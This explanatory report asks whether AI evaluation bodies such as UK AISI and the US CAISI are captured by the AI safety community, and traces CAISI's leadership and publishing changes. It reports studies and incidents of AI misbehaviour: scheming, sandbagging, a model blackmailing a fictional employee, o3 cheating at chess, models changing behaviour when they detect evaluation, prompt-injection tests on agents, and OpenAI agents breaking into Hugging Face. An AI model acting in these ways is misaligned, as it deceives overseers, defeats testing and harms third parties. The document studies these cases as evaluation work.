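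That exchange shows how much harder it is to regulate advisers' views than their financial interests. A court can check whether an adviser owns shares in a company, but to judge whether a committee is balanced, it has to decide which opinions deserve a place and how many seats each should have.

Kennedy's allies have accused the paediatricians of conflicts of interest too. The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* quotes a lawyer for Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group Kennedy used to lead, calling the academy "deeply conflicted". The academy receives money from several vaccine manufacturers, including Pfizer and Merck. That is a fair reason to examine its arguments carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the new advisers were qualified.

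Jaxen reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the appeal was still pending in mid-November. The CDC was seeking nominations for new committee members. The committee had not met since December 2025, had cancelled three meetings, and was next due to meet in late February 2027. The government says that in the meantime the committee has too few members to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines.

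## How can capture be told from ordinary recruitment, and what does the record show?

A body whose staff mostly share one background may be captured, or it may have hired the only people who could do the job. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and journalists are too quick to choose the first explanation. They think anyone who alleges capture should provide three things:

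1. A description of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the interest of an industry or another group.
3. Action by the group that was meant to produce the shift, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture. Nearly every policy benefits someone. For example, OpenAI could use UK AISI's verdict on GPT-5.5's cyber skills as advertising, but that is no evidence that OpenAI influenced the verdict.

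Carpenter and Moss also warn against treating a prediction of capture as proof of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He expected the commission regulating the railroads to adopt the railroads' point of view as it got older. His letter records only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Similarly, Paul Christiano's podcast interview gives a reason to expect bias in his later work but is not an example of it.

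The standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the best-documented American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct airline regulator, and even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They admit that such a demanding standard may miss some real capture.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, a special interest reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off abolishing the policy or replacing both the policy and the agency. Proof that a movement had skewed a few of UK AISI's priorities would therefore not justify closing the institute unless the damage was also shown to outweigh the value of its testing.

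### Where to find the public interest

Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from laws that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. The nearest equivalents for UK AISI are its founding paper and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. The passage of the declaration that Araujo and colleagues quote covers deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentions disinformation.

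By that measure, UK AISI's staff have not obviously moved it away from its purpose, because governments had already endorsed work on both cyberattacks and loss of control. But some critics say that laboratories or effective altruists persuaded the politicians before the institute existed. Carpenter and Moss's definition allows for this, since a group can capture the law as well as the agency that applies it. The mandate is then part of the dispute, so it cannot be the measure of the public interest. These critics need to defend some other measure, such as an estimate of how much harm each kind of testing prevents per pound spent.

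Evidence about staff can help only with the narrower accusation that they moved the body away from its mandate.

### When the motive is a belief

Carpenter and Moss write mainly about industries, but they accept that activists who care more than the public about safety, for example, could capture a regulator. Their standard needs some changes to fit such a case.

Some definitions of capture require the group to knowingly push policy away from the public interest. A company can do this, because it can know that a lenient rule will earn it money at other people's expense. But a person who thinks AI may end humanity believes that testing for this serves everyone. Read literally, these definitions would mean that sincere people could never capture anything. A more workable definition requires that the group deliberately worked to make the body adopt its priorities, and that the staff kept to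 those priorities when the evidence or their mandate called for different ones. The second condition separates a captured expert from one who has an opinion but will change it.

Anyone alleging capture also has to define the group's interest. A company's interest is mostly money, but for a movement, the accuser has to write down, before looking at the results, what the movement would want the body to test and find. CAISI's modest findings about GPT-5.5, for example, are evidence against capture by people who expect a catastrophe, but a laboratory that had captured CAISI would have wanted them. An accuser who doesn't first say which group captured the body could use almost any finding as evidence.

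Finally, capture requires someone to have acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss apply the same rule to cultural capture, counting a change in the intellectual climate only if it harms the public and was deliberately caused by those who gain from it. If 50 worried researchers each decide independently to apply for government jobs, the resulting body may be biased, but it has not been captured.

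Some people in the AI case did act deliberately. Researchers urged their contacts to join the UK taskforce, and Open Philanthropy paid for AI fellows in Washington. But those who allege capture have not shown that these efforts changed an evaluation body's work.

### Five tests

Nobody can set up the same evaluation body twice with different staff and compare the results, so an investigator has to combine several weaker checks.

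| What to compare | Evidence for capture | Evidence against capture |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the qualified pool | One community supplies far more recruits than its share of qualified people | Its share of recruits is close to its share of the pool |
| Job criteria with the task | Requirements select for membership or belief without helping the work | Anyone with the necessary skill can meet them |
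| Findings with the community's expectations | Results nearly always confirm what the community believed | Staff publish results and criticism that the community would dislike |
| Results with outsiders' attempts to reproduce them | Outsiders get different results, and the body's errors lean one way | Outsiders with other convictions get much the same results |
| Forecasts with events | Most errors are in the direction of the community's fears or hopes | Errors fall in both directions |

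A body passes a test if the evidence counts against capture and fails if it counts in favour. These marks involve judgement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates UK AISI and five other ways of governing AI against six criteria from political theory, and warns that another analyst could reasonably rate the borderline cases differently. The same applies here, so it would help if people with opposing views of AI safety marked the bodies separately.

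### Staff and the qualified pool

Suppose 70 percent of the people qualified to test frontier models come from safety organisations, and a body hires 30 qualified people without regard to where they come from. On average, 21 of the 30 will come from safety organisations. That number would reflect the labour market, so it would not be grounds for criticising how the body hires.

If a body draws 30 hires independently from a large pool in which 70 percent of people come from safety organisations, the probability that 27 or more of the hires come from those organisations is about 1 percent. This is the sum of C(30, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(30−k) for k from 27 to 30, where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. Hiring 27 people from safety organisations would therefore be a good reason to look closely at how the body recruits.

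The test easily misses moderate favouritism. If favouritism raised the chance that each hire was a safety candidate from 70 to 80 percent, the body would hire 27 or more of them only about 12 percent of the time. The test can also wrongly implicate a neutral employer, which would reach 27 just as often if safety candidates actually made up 80 percent of the pool. Estimating that share to within ten points would be difficult when people disagree about who is qualified.

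Hires are also not independent if recruits bring colleagues. Suppose the 30 recruits arrive as 15 pairs, and both members of each pair come from the same kind of organisation. The chance of 27 or more then rises to about 3.5 percent, almost four times as high, even though the employer has no preference.

The comparison can fail completely if one funder created the pool. Suppose 70 of 100 qualified people come from safety organisations, and a single donor paid to train 60 of those 70. A neutral employer hiring 30 people would expect to take 21 from safety organisations. Without the donor, there would be 40 qualified people, only 10 of them from safety organisations, and the same employer would expect to take seven or eight. A body that hires 21 therefore passes the test, although the donor's money nearly tripled the number. Hiring figures can't show whether the donor wanted influence or trained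 people for work that nobody else would pay for.

The job advert can also distort the pool. Suppose another 100 people, none from safety organisations, could do the work but lack the "frontier AI" experience that the advert requires. The real pool is then 200 people, 35 percent of them from safety organisations. A neutral employer would hire ten or eleven people from safety organisations on average, and 21 or more only about once in 10,000 times. Hiring 21 therefore looks fair only if the pool is limited to people who meet the advert's requirements.

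There isn't enough data to apply this test to UK AISI. Neither the institute's own account of its staff nor the one in The New York Times breaks them down by previous employer. The institute could publish totals for laboratories, safety nonprofits, universities, intelligence agencies and other employers without identifying anyone. Similar totals for rejected applicants would be even more useful, because they would show who else wanted the work and may have been qualified for it.

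The test also lacks data for the US unit. Gina Raimondo's 2024 announcement gave the backgrounds of five new leaders, but their jobs ranged from testing models to policy, so they did not come from a single pool of candidates.

### Job criteria and the task

Job criteria are easier to judge because adverts are public. For each requirement, an investigator can ask whether someone who did not meet it would do the work worse. A safeguards tester who had never used a language model would probably struggle at first. But not fearing human extinction would not make a tester worse at counting successful attacks, so requiring that fear would be a test of belief. Many requirements are harder to classify, such as "experience in AI safety", which can mean either having a skill or belonging to a social circle.

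UK AISI fails this test for its first year or so. It measured its success in years of frontier AI experience, which some of the work did not require, and it advertised a post outside the usual open competition. But it counted years at DeepMind as much as years at a safety nonprofit, so the failure is better evidence of narrow recruitment than of capture by a movement.

The safeguards post that the institute advertised in September 2026 was open to people with no links to the safety community, so the institute passes on that post. But the advert shows only who could apply, not how applicants were treated. If equally skilled candidates without such links rarely reached the interview, the institute would fail.

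Christiano's experience matched his job at the US unit, so the unit meets the criteria for that one appointment. The anonymous allegation that officials rushed his hiring remains unresolved.

### Votes at the Federal Communications Commission

To find out whether officials' backgrounds affect their work, researchers have to examine the work itself. Two studies of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examined commissioners' decisions. Gormley (1979) found that movement from the broadcasting industry to the FCC was associated with a higher likelihood of decisions that favoured broadcasters. Cohen (1986) also considered the jobs commissioners took afterwards, and found that an industry background was unimportant in explaining how they voted. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* contrasts the two results.

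The disagreement is a reason not to rely on a single study of this kind. The method is still better than a list of former employers, because its results could have counted for or against capture.

AI evaluation bodies do not publish votes by individual testers, but they could run a similar comparison. They could give the same anonymised test results to former laboratory staff, safety researchers and people from neither background, and ask each person to rate how dangerous the model is. If former laboratory staff consistently gave lower ratings than the others, that would be evidence that their background affected their judgement, though it wouldn't show who was right.

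Recording how long ago each person left a laboratory would also help. *Exposing the Revolving Door* makes a similar comparison, finding that companies became more likely to win government contracts after hiring officials who had left an agency within the previous two years, but not after hiring people who had left earlier, whose knowledge and contacts were presumably out of date. A tester's loyalty to old colleagues might also fade with time, whereas a belief about AI need not. If the gap were the same for people who had left long ago, belief would therefore be the more likely cause.

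Votes may not show influence over the agenda. NewsLab's account of another FCC study explains that influence can also take the form of "policy silences". Even if an AI evaluation body's results were accurate and unbiased, they would not show that its staff had never considered some other danger.

### A critique from inside UK AISI

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, is the clearest evidence that UK AISI's staff can disagree with the AI safety community. All 12 authors listed the institute as their affiliation. The paper criticises research into "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want it to have. Scheming is a major concern for people who fear loss of control, because a scheming system might hide its abilities or intentions from its testers.

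Summerfield and colleagues compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers recorded such impressive moments without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, then documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, which repeatedly asked for an orange and followed no grammar.

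The UK AISI researchers saw the same mistakes in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. For example, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceive him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Later accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

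Summerfield and colleagues also criticised the lack of a proper comparison. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They urged governments to invest in research on the problem. Summerfield and colleagues replied that a model that simply follows instructions would produce the same result. They made a similar point about experiments in which a model has to choose between finishing its task and letting someone shut it down. A model that wavered between recommending two desserts after conflicting instructions would be behaving in formally the same way, they argued, but would not be considered a threat to humanity.

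They also objected to contrived scenarios and to descriptions of models as if they had human intentions. In one experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had ruled out other ways for it to achieve its goal and put it under strong pressure. In another, models played chess against a powerful program, and the study counted some unexpected moves as "hacking", although they might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues did accept that OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, had cheated.

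The paper even raises the charge of ideological bias. It says the main research comes mostly from a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors who expect very powerful AI soon, and it warns of "groupthink" and motivated reasoning. As far as the UK AISI researchers could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had been formally peer reviewed. In 2023, a bipartisan group on the House Science Committee made a similar complaint about AI safety research.

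On this evidence, UK AISI passes the test of producing findings that go against expectations. A body that the community controlled would have had good reason to discourage the paper. At the IMF, by comparison, some senior staff thought that strongly contrary views could end a career.

But it is a qualified pass. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the methods, but they also give several reasons why AI might come to scheme, and say they want better research because the danger deserves to be taken seriously. Summerfield came to the institute from cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and led its work on society, so the paper may reflect one team's background more than the views of colleagues who study loss of control. That would be a reason to hire people from different fields, but outsiders would learn little about the other teams from the paper.

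Some safety researchers could fairly reply that a single example proves that a behaviour is possible, and one of the studies the paper criticises claimed no more than that. Measuring how often a model does something in ordinary use requires the controlled experiments the UK AISI researchers want. Their criticism applies to the evidence available in mid-2025, and newer models and experiments need to be judged separately.

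### The cyber results and the research agenda

UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 is a second check on its findings. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, a result alarmists could quote. But the institute reported the model's failures, the margins of error and the defences its ranges lacked just as openly. Staff who wanted to frighten ministers could have omitted these points or made them less clear. UK AISI passes on this report too, although a careful account of its tests cannot show whether it chose the right ones.

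The balance of the institute's research is harder to judge. The institute has worked on, or recruited for, all four areas listed in its founding paper, so work on loss of control has not replaced work on the other three.

A few examples from each area do not show how UK AISI divides its money or its researchers' time. An institute that spent 90 percent of its budget on loss of control could still produce a good study of persuasion every year. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI safety institutes may duplicate the work of existing bodies. A small programme on bias could therefore be a sensible division of labour, provided that another agency was doing that work. The evidence does not clearly show whether UK AISI's agenda is balanced.

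### Can outsiders reproduce the results?

UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes it easier for outsiders to check evaluations. To repeat a particular result, they also need the same tasks, the same version of the model, the scaffold around it and enough computing power. Someone who tried the same attack with the public version of GPT-5.5 and a small token budget might fail even if UK AISI had reported its result honestly.

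Small samples also make replication harder. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on the corporate network were 10 percent, another team that made ten attempts would have a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes. That result would seem to contradict UK AISI's but would be compatible with it. With 50 attempts, the chance of no successes would fall to about 0.5 percent, so seeing none would be much stronger evidence that the two results conflict.

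UK AISI passes an outside check on one finding, because OpenAI revised the cyber safeguards that UK AISI had got around. OpenAI would have preferred to hear that its safeguards worked, so its decision to change them suggests the weakness was real.

The cyber test of GPT-5.5 by the US unit, CAISI, is weaker support for UK AISI's capability scores, because CAISI's specialists probed the model by hand instead of repeating the British tests and compared it with a different older model. But both bodies found a fairly modest advance, despite having different staff and answering to different governments. Serious bias in one body's staff would probably have produced a larger disagreement, so the result is some evidence against it. It does not reproduce UK AISI's scores, though, and is not enough by itself for a pass.

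Even a successful reproduction can mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. Rost writes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues were more cautious about an earlier study of this. A model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, they argued, may not recognise that it is being tested itself. If Rost is right, two honest teams with opposite convictions could get the same wrong score.

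The US unit faces an extra difficulty when it compares American models with those of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, because NIST directs it both to assess foreign rivals' systems and to represent US interests. A finding that a Chinese model was weaker or less secure than American ones would suit national policy but might also be true. When the government chooses to examine Chinese models, that is ordinary political direction. The results would be suspect if the testers spent more effort getting American models to perform well, compared the Chinese model only with the best American ones, or left out tests on which it did better.

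Outsiders can check some of this. If a company has published its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), anyone with enough computing power can run the model and repeat the tests. Results from researchers in a country with no stake in the rivalry would be especially convincing. If they confirmed the unit's scores, critics could still object to how the unit described them, but would have little reason to think that policy had distorted the measurements. If the Chinese model consistently scored better when others ran the tests, the unit would fail this check, and the likely cause would be national policy rather than effective altruism.

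### Forecasts and the 2026 break-in

Testers' forecasts could reveal bias that doesn't show in their measurements. Suppose a team makes 20 separate forecasts and gives each event a 30 percent chance. About six of the events should happen. If only two do, the team was either unlucky or too alarmed, and an unbiased team would see two or fewer only about 4 percent of the time. Such a record would be much better evidence of bias than where the testers used to work.

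The best-known predictions cannot be scored. UK AISI attached no date or probability to its warning about GPT-5.5 and small company networks, and Christiano's estimate of the chance of doom applies only once AI reaches human level. These statements therefore provide no data for the forecast test for either body. An example of a forecast that could be scored is a 40 percent chance that a model will complete a particular range in at least half its attempts by the end of 2027.

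In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. People who worry about loss of control had long warned that AI agents might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. The break-in makes it much harder to dismiss that warning as science fiction, or to argue that such behaviour occurs only in scenarios researchers have invented.

The US unit's focus on "demonstrable risks" did not explicitly include loss of control, but unauthorised attacks by AI agents are now a demonstrable risk. The unit could study them as a cybersecurity problem, though a specialist in cyberattacks might focus more on how the agents got in than on why they tried.

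The break-in does not prove the community's larger claims. An agent can do something harmful because it pursues its task too aggressively, without planning to deceive people or gain power. An investigator would need evidence of a hidden goal to call the break-in scheming, and Summerfield and colleagues' warnings about reading human intentions into a model's behaviour would still apply. One break-in is also weak evidence about how often agents act this way, and even weaker evidence about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

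The break-in should still change how much people trust different forecasters. Suppose one group had given such a break-in a 40 percent chance in 2026 and another had given it 10 percent. If one of these two groups must have the better model of the danger, an observer who initially trusted both equally should now think there is an 80 percent chance that it is the first. That would be a good reason to listen to the first group about agents, but not to accept everything else it believes.

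The break-in doesn't show whether hiring was fair. A government that recruited only through friends and turned away better candidates could still have hired staff who were right about agents, while a perfectly open competition could have selected people who did not see the danger coming. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the first government's body would not be captured if its staff's work served the public, but the rejected candidates would still have a legitimate complaint.

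## What has happened to the US body's staff since 2025?

The US unit has been less stable than UK AISI. It has been renamed twice since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in 2026 it lost two directors in about three months. One of them, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

### The first months of the new administration

Trump inherited a unit that had about a dozen staff in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the unit went through "significant changes" at the start of his term, and was expected to switch from AI safety to speeding up AI. It is unclear how many staff left, or whether the government dismissed any of them. Because the unit was little more than a year old, many of its staff were probably recent hires still on probation, whom federal agencies can dismiss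 more easily than established staff. General cuts could therefore have removed many of them even if no one was targeting AI safety.

Losses elsewhere in the government are better documented. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (Political Wire, 2025) quotes a report that the new administration quickly pushed out most of the AI specialists who had worked on problems such as long waits for Social Security, and that agencies were soon looking for people with the same experience. These specialists were improving public services rather than testing AI for catastrophic risks, so a dislike of effective altruism is unlikely to explain their removal. According to NIST, acting officials held at least six of its own senior posts in June 2025, including those of chief counsel and chief financial officer.

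After the unit was renamed that month, most of its work still required the same skills. It kept its work on weapons and cyber risks, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* added the task of looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in rivals' systems.

The unit also kept working. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and evaluated another Chinese model that November, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the agreements it announced with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST (2026). The companies evidently thought the unit was worth dealing with, though they may also have wanted to please the administration.

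### Two accounts of Collin Burns's removal

The Commerce Department picked Burns to run CAISI in April 2026. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. Axios says he was reportedly pushed out after four days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being brought on board when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, but later changed the story.

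These accounts conflict over whether Burns had really started, but they may be compatible on why he lost the job. A department might well "move in a different direction" because the White House objects to a candidate's last employer. The Post's explanation is the only specific one, since the department gave no other reason in its published comments, such as doubts about his ability. If the Post is right, the objection came late and from outside the department. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic, so the officials who picked him presumably knew he had worked there and did not mind.

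### The administration's quarrel with Anthropic

When Burns was removed in April, the government and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* dates the Pentagon's effective blacklisting of Anthropic to February.

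There are at least three reasons why the White House might have rejected him. Officials may have wanted to avoid anyone connected to a company they were fighting in court. They may have worried that he would be too lenient when testing a recent employer's models. Or they may have disliked the beliefs about AI risk that they associated with Anthropic, which is the only one of these reasons that would amount to screening for ideology.

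The first reason fits the reports best. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, which a general worry about conflicts of interest would have covered, but neither account mentions that as a problem. The accounts also don't mention his beliefs, whereas the reported objections to Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024 were to his links with effective altruism and longtermism.

By then, people who believed that AI models could be dangerous could also have influence in the administration. On 17 April, Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) announced a meeting about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the headline called dangerous. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had been receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and had helped to reopen contact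 with the company. Mitchell adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using the model. Within the same few months, the government was punishing Anthropic, listening to its warnings and reportedly using its product.

The quarrel resumed in June, when the Commerce Department cited national security and made Anthropic block foreign users from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sy and Hudgins call the move unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. A White House official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, but blamed both disputes on Anthropic's poor communication.

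The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own account of the researchers' view, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, CAISI's staff could still reach a conclusion that helped a company their own department had just penalised.

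Burns's case alone can't show whether the administration screens for belief. An investigator would need to know how it treated a candidate with similar views and no link to Anthropic, or an Anthropic engineer who thought the risks were exaggerated. It would also help to know whether CAISI's ordinary researchers from laboratories and safety nonprofits kept their jobs. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s removal of all 17 vaccine advisers is stronger evidence of a purge because most of them had declared no conflict of interest, whereas Burns was one man with a recent tie to a company that CAISI tests.

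### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall's background was in managing government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and spent more than three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Just before his appointment he was advising the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). This experience was good preparation for running a technical office and dealing with the security agencies, but it did not include hands-on work at an AI laboratory, so he would have depended on his staff for that expertise.

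He resigned on 20 July. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason. According to *Scoop*, a Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary.

In the April statement that Mitchell quotes, the department's spokesman announced that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not mention an interim role. An official's claim in July that the role was interim could still be true, since Fall was already in the department and stepped in at short notice. But the department had an obvious reason to make a second departure in three months look planned, and an April announcement calling him an interim director would be much better evidence.

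Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier and kept that job. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". On 8 November the Associated Press reported that there still wasn't one, and in late November NIST's page for the unit showed no announcement of one.

### What did the unit stop publishing?

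On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. He directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it more widely. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, was not among the bodies in charge of the classified tests.

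A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's account of the Journal's report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

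But CAISI published again more than five weeks after the reported pause. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, CAISI finished testing it on 8 July, and CAISI published the results on 17 July. The pause may have been short, it may have covered only American models, or someone may have allowed an exception.

An exemption for Chinese models would make some sense. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and test it, so there was less to keep secret, and the published results suited a government that wanted to compare Chinese models with American ones. In a letter on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) had asked Cairncross and another White House official to let CAISI publish where possible, and praised its earlier reports on DeepSeek. It is unclear whether the letter made any difference.

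The assessment also contained scores for American models, so the pause did not keep all such findings from the public. But the assessment had no section on propaganda and censorship in the Chinese model's answers. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department in August why CAISI had stopped publishing that information. The omission might be due to an order, a shortage of staff or a change in priorities.

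In November the Associated Press wrote that the unit had stopped publishing its research. That seems right for assessments of particular models, since the only news item on the unit's page late that month was the assessment of GLM-5.2. The AP's claim is too broad if it includes work on methods, because the unit was still asking for comments on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift.

### The skills behind the July assessment

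CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is also the best public evidence of what the unit could still do after a year and a half of upheaval. The testers took 22 days from the model's release to produce a 21-page document covering general ability, hacking, resistance to attack and safeguards.

The testers were competent at elicitation. They used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. They also reproduced two of the company's own results to check that they had set the model up correctly. Testers who wanted a Chinese model to look weak could have skipped both steps.

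The US body's staff could also build environments for testing agents. In one test, a model handled a simulated office worker's emails, calendar and documents while attackers hid instructions in the material. The staff tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one against each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but software that searched for new attacks did better. For a separate hacking test, the staff rebuilt a university benchmark using Inspect, UK AISI's free software.

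The staff's work let them challenge a company's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The test is private, so developers can't train on the questions, but outsiders can't repeat it either.

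The biology work was less thorough. CAISI measured whether the models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The assessment also did not include a human-uplift trial, though its absence from a three-week study does not prove that the unit could no longer run one. Without a list of who worked there before 2025 and who remained, outsiders cannot tell which skills the unit lost.

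### Closer to the White House

By October the administration was planning to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA, citing The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the unit was still about the same size as in 2024, three people would be about a quarter of its staff. The report did not name them, so their backgrounds are unknown.

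The White House was already involved by then. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job.

In November the Associated Press said the staff reported informally to a White House office, but it did not confirm the planned move. Critics worried about secrecy as well as interference with the unit's findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that treating model safety as a national security matter meant giving less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thought officials should explain such decisions in public.

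Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible for an office with a tiny budget and no permanent director. Both views could be right, since a unit could gain money and influence while losing the freedom to publish an embarrassing result.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other members as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and a senior Pentagon official. The US body may have needed an ally, but none of the four represents NIST. Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force answers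 to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Affiliation, money and political conflict

The unit still has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to roughly $195,000. At that salary, $10 million would cover about 51 people, with nothing left for computing or other expenses. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

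The US unit's small size cannot be blamed on how the Trump administration chose its leaders, because its budget was about the same in 2024, under Biden. The executive order and the contest between departments explain the pause in publishing better than anyone's former employer does, since the pause began under Fall, who is not reported to have worked at an AI lab. In June, Axios described friction between Cairncross and Bessent, who both had a part in deciding who would test frontier models.

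These causes are hardest to separate in recruitment. A laboratory researcher considering a government job in May 2026 would have seen Burns removed within days. Gailmard and Patty's model predicts that job insecurity discourages even people who care about the work from becoming experts. But the same researcher would also have faced a large pay cut, an employer with an uncertain future and possibly a ban on publishing. A fall in applications from Anthropic alone would point to the Burns affair, while a similar fall across all laboratories would suggest that pay or general instability mattered more.

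### Attempts to put the unit into law

Congress has shown more support for the unit than its budget suggests. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the unit in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the unit could hire. If the cap stayed in place and was too low, it would limit hiring even if Congress later provided more money.

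A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the unit or reassign its work. It wouldn't necessarily stop a president from rejecting a director because of a former employer, unless Congress also set rules for appointing and removing directors.

At the start of December, the unit apparently still had no law of its own. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already proposed a federal testing role in her principles for AI regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting a wider AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the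 scope and timing of any new law uncertain while the parties share power (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Another bill could leave the unit with less to do. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a proposal from 10 November that would require testing of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the NSA would carry out the reviews.

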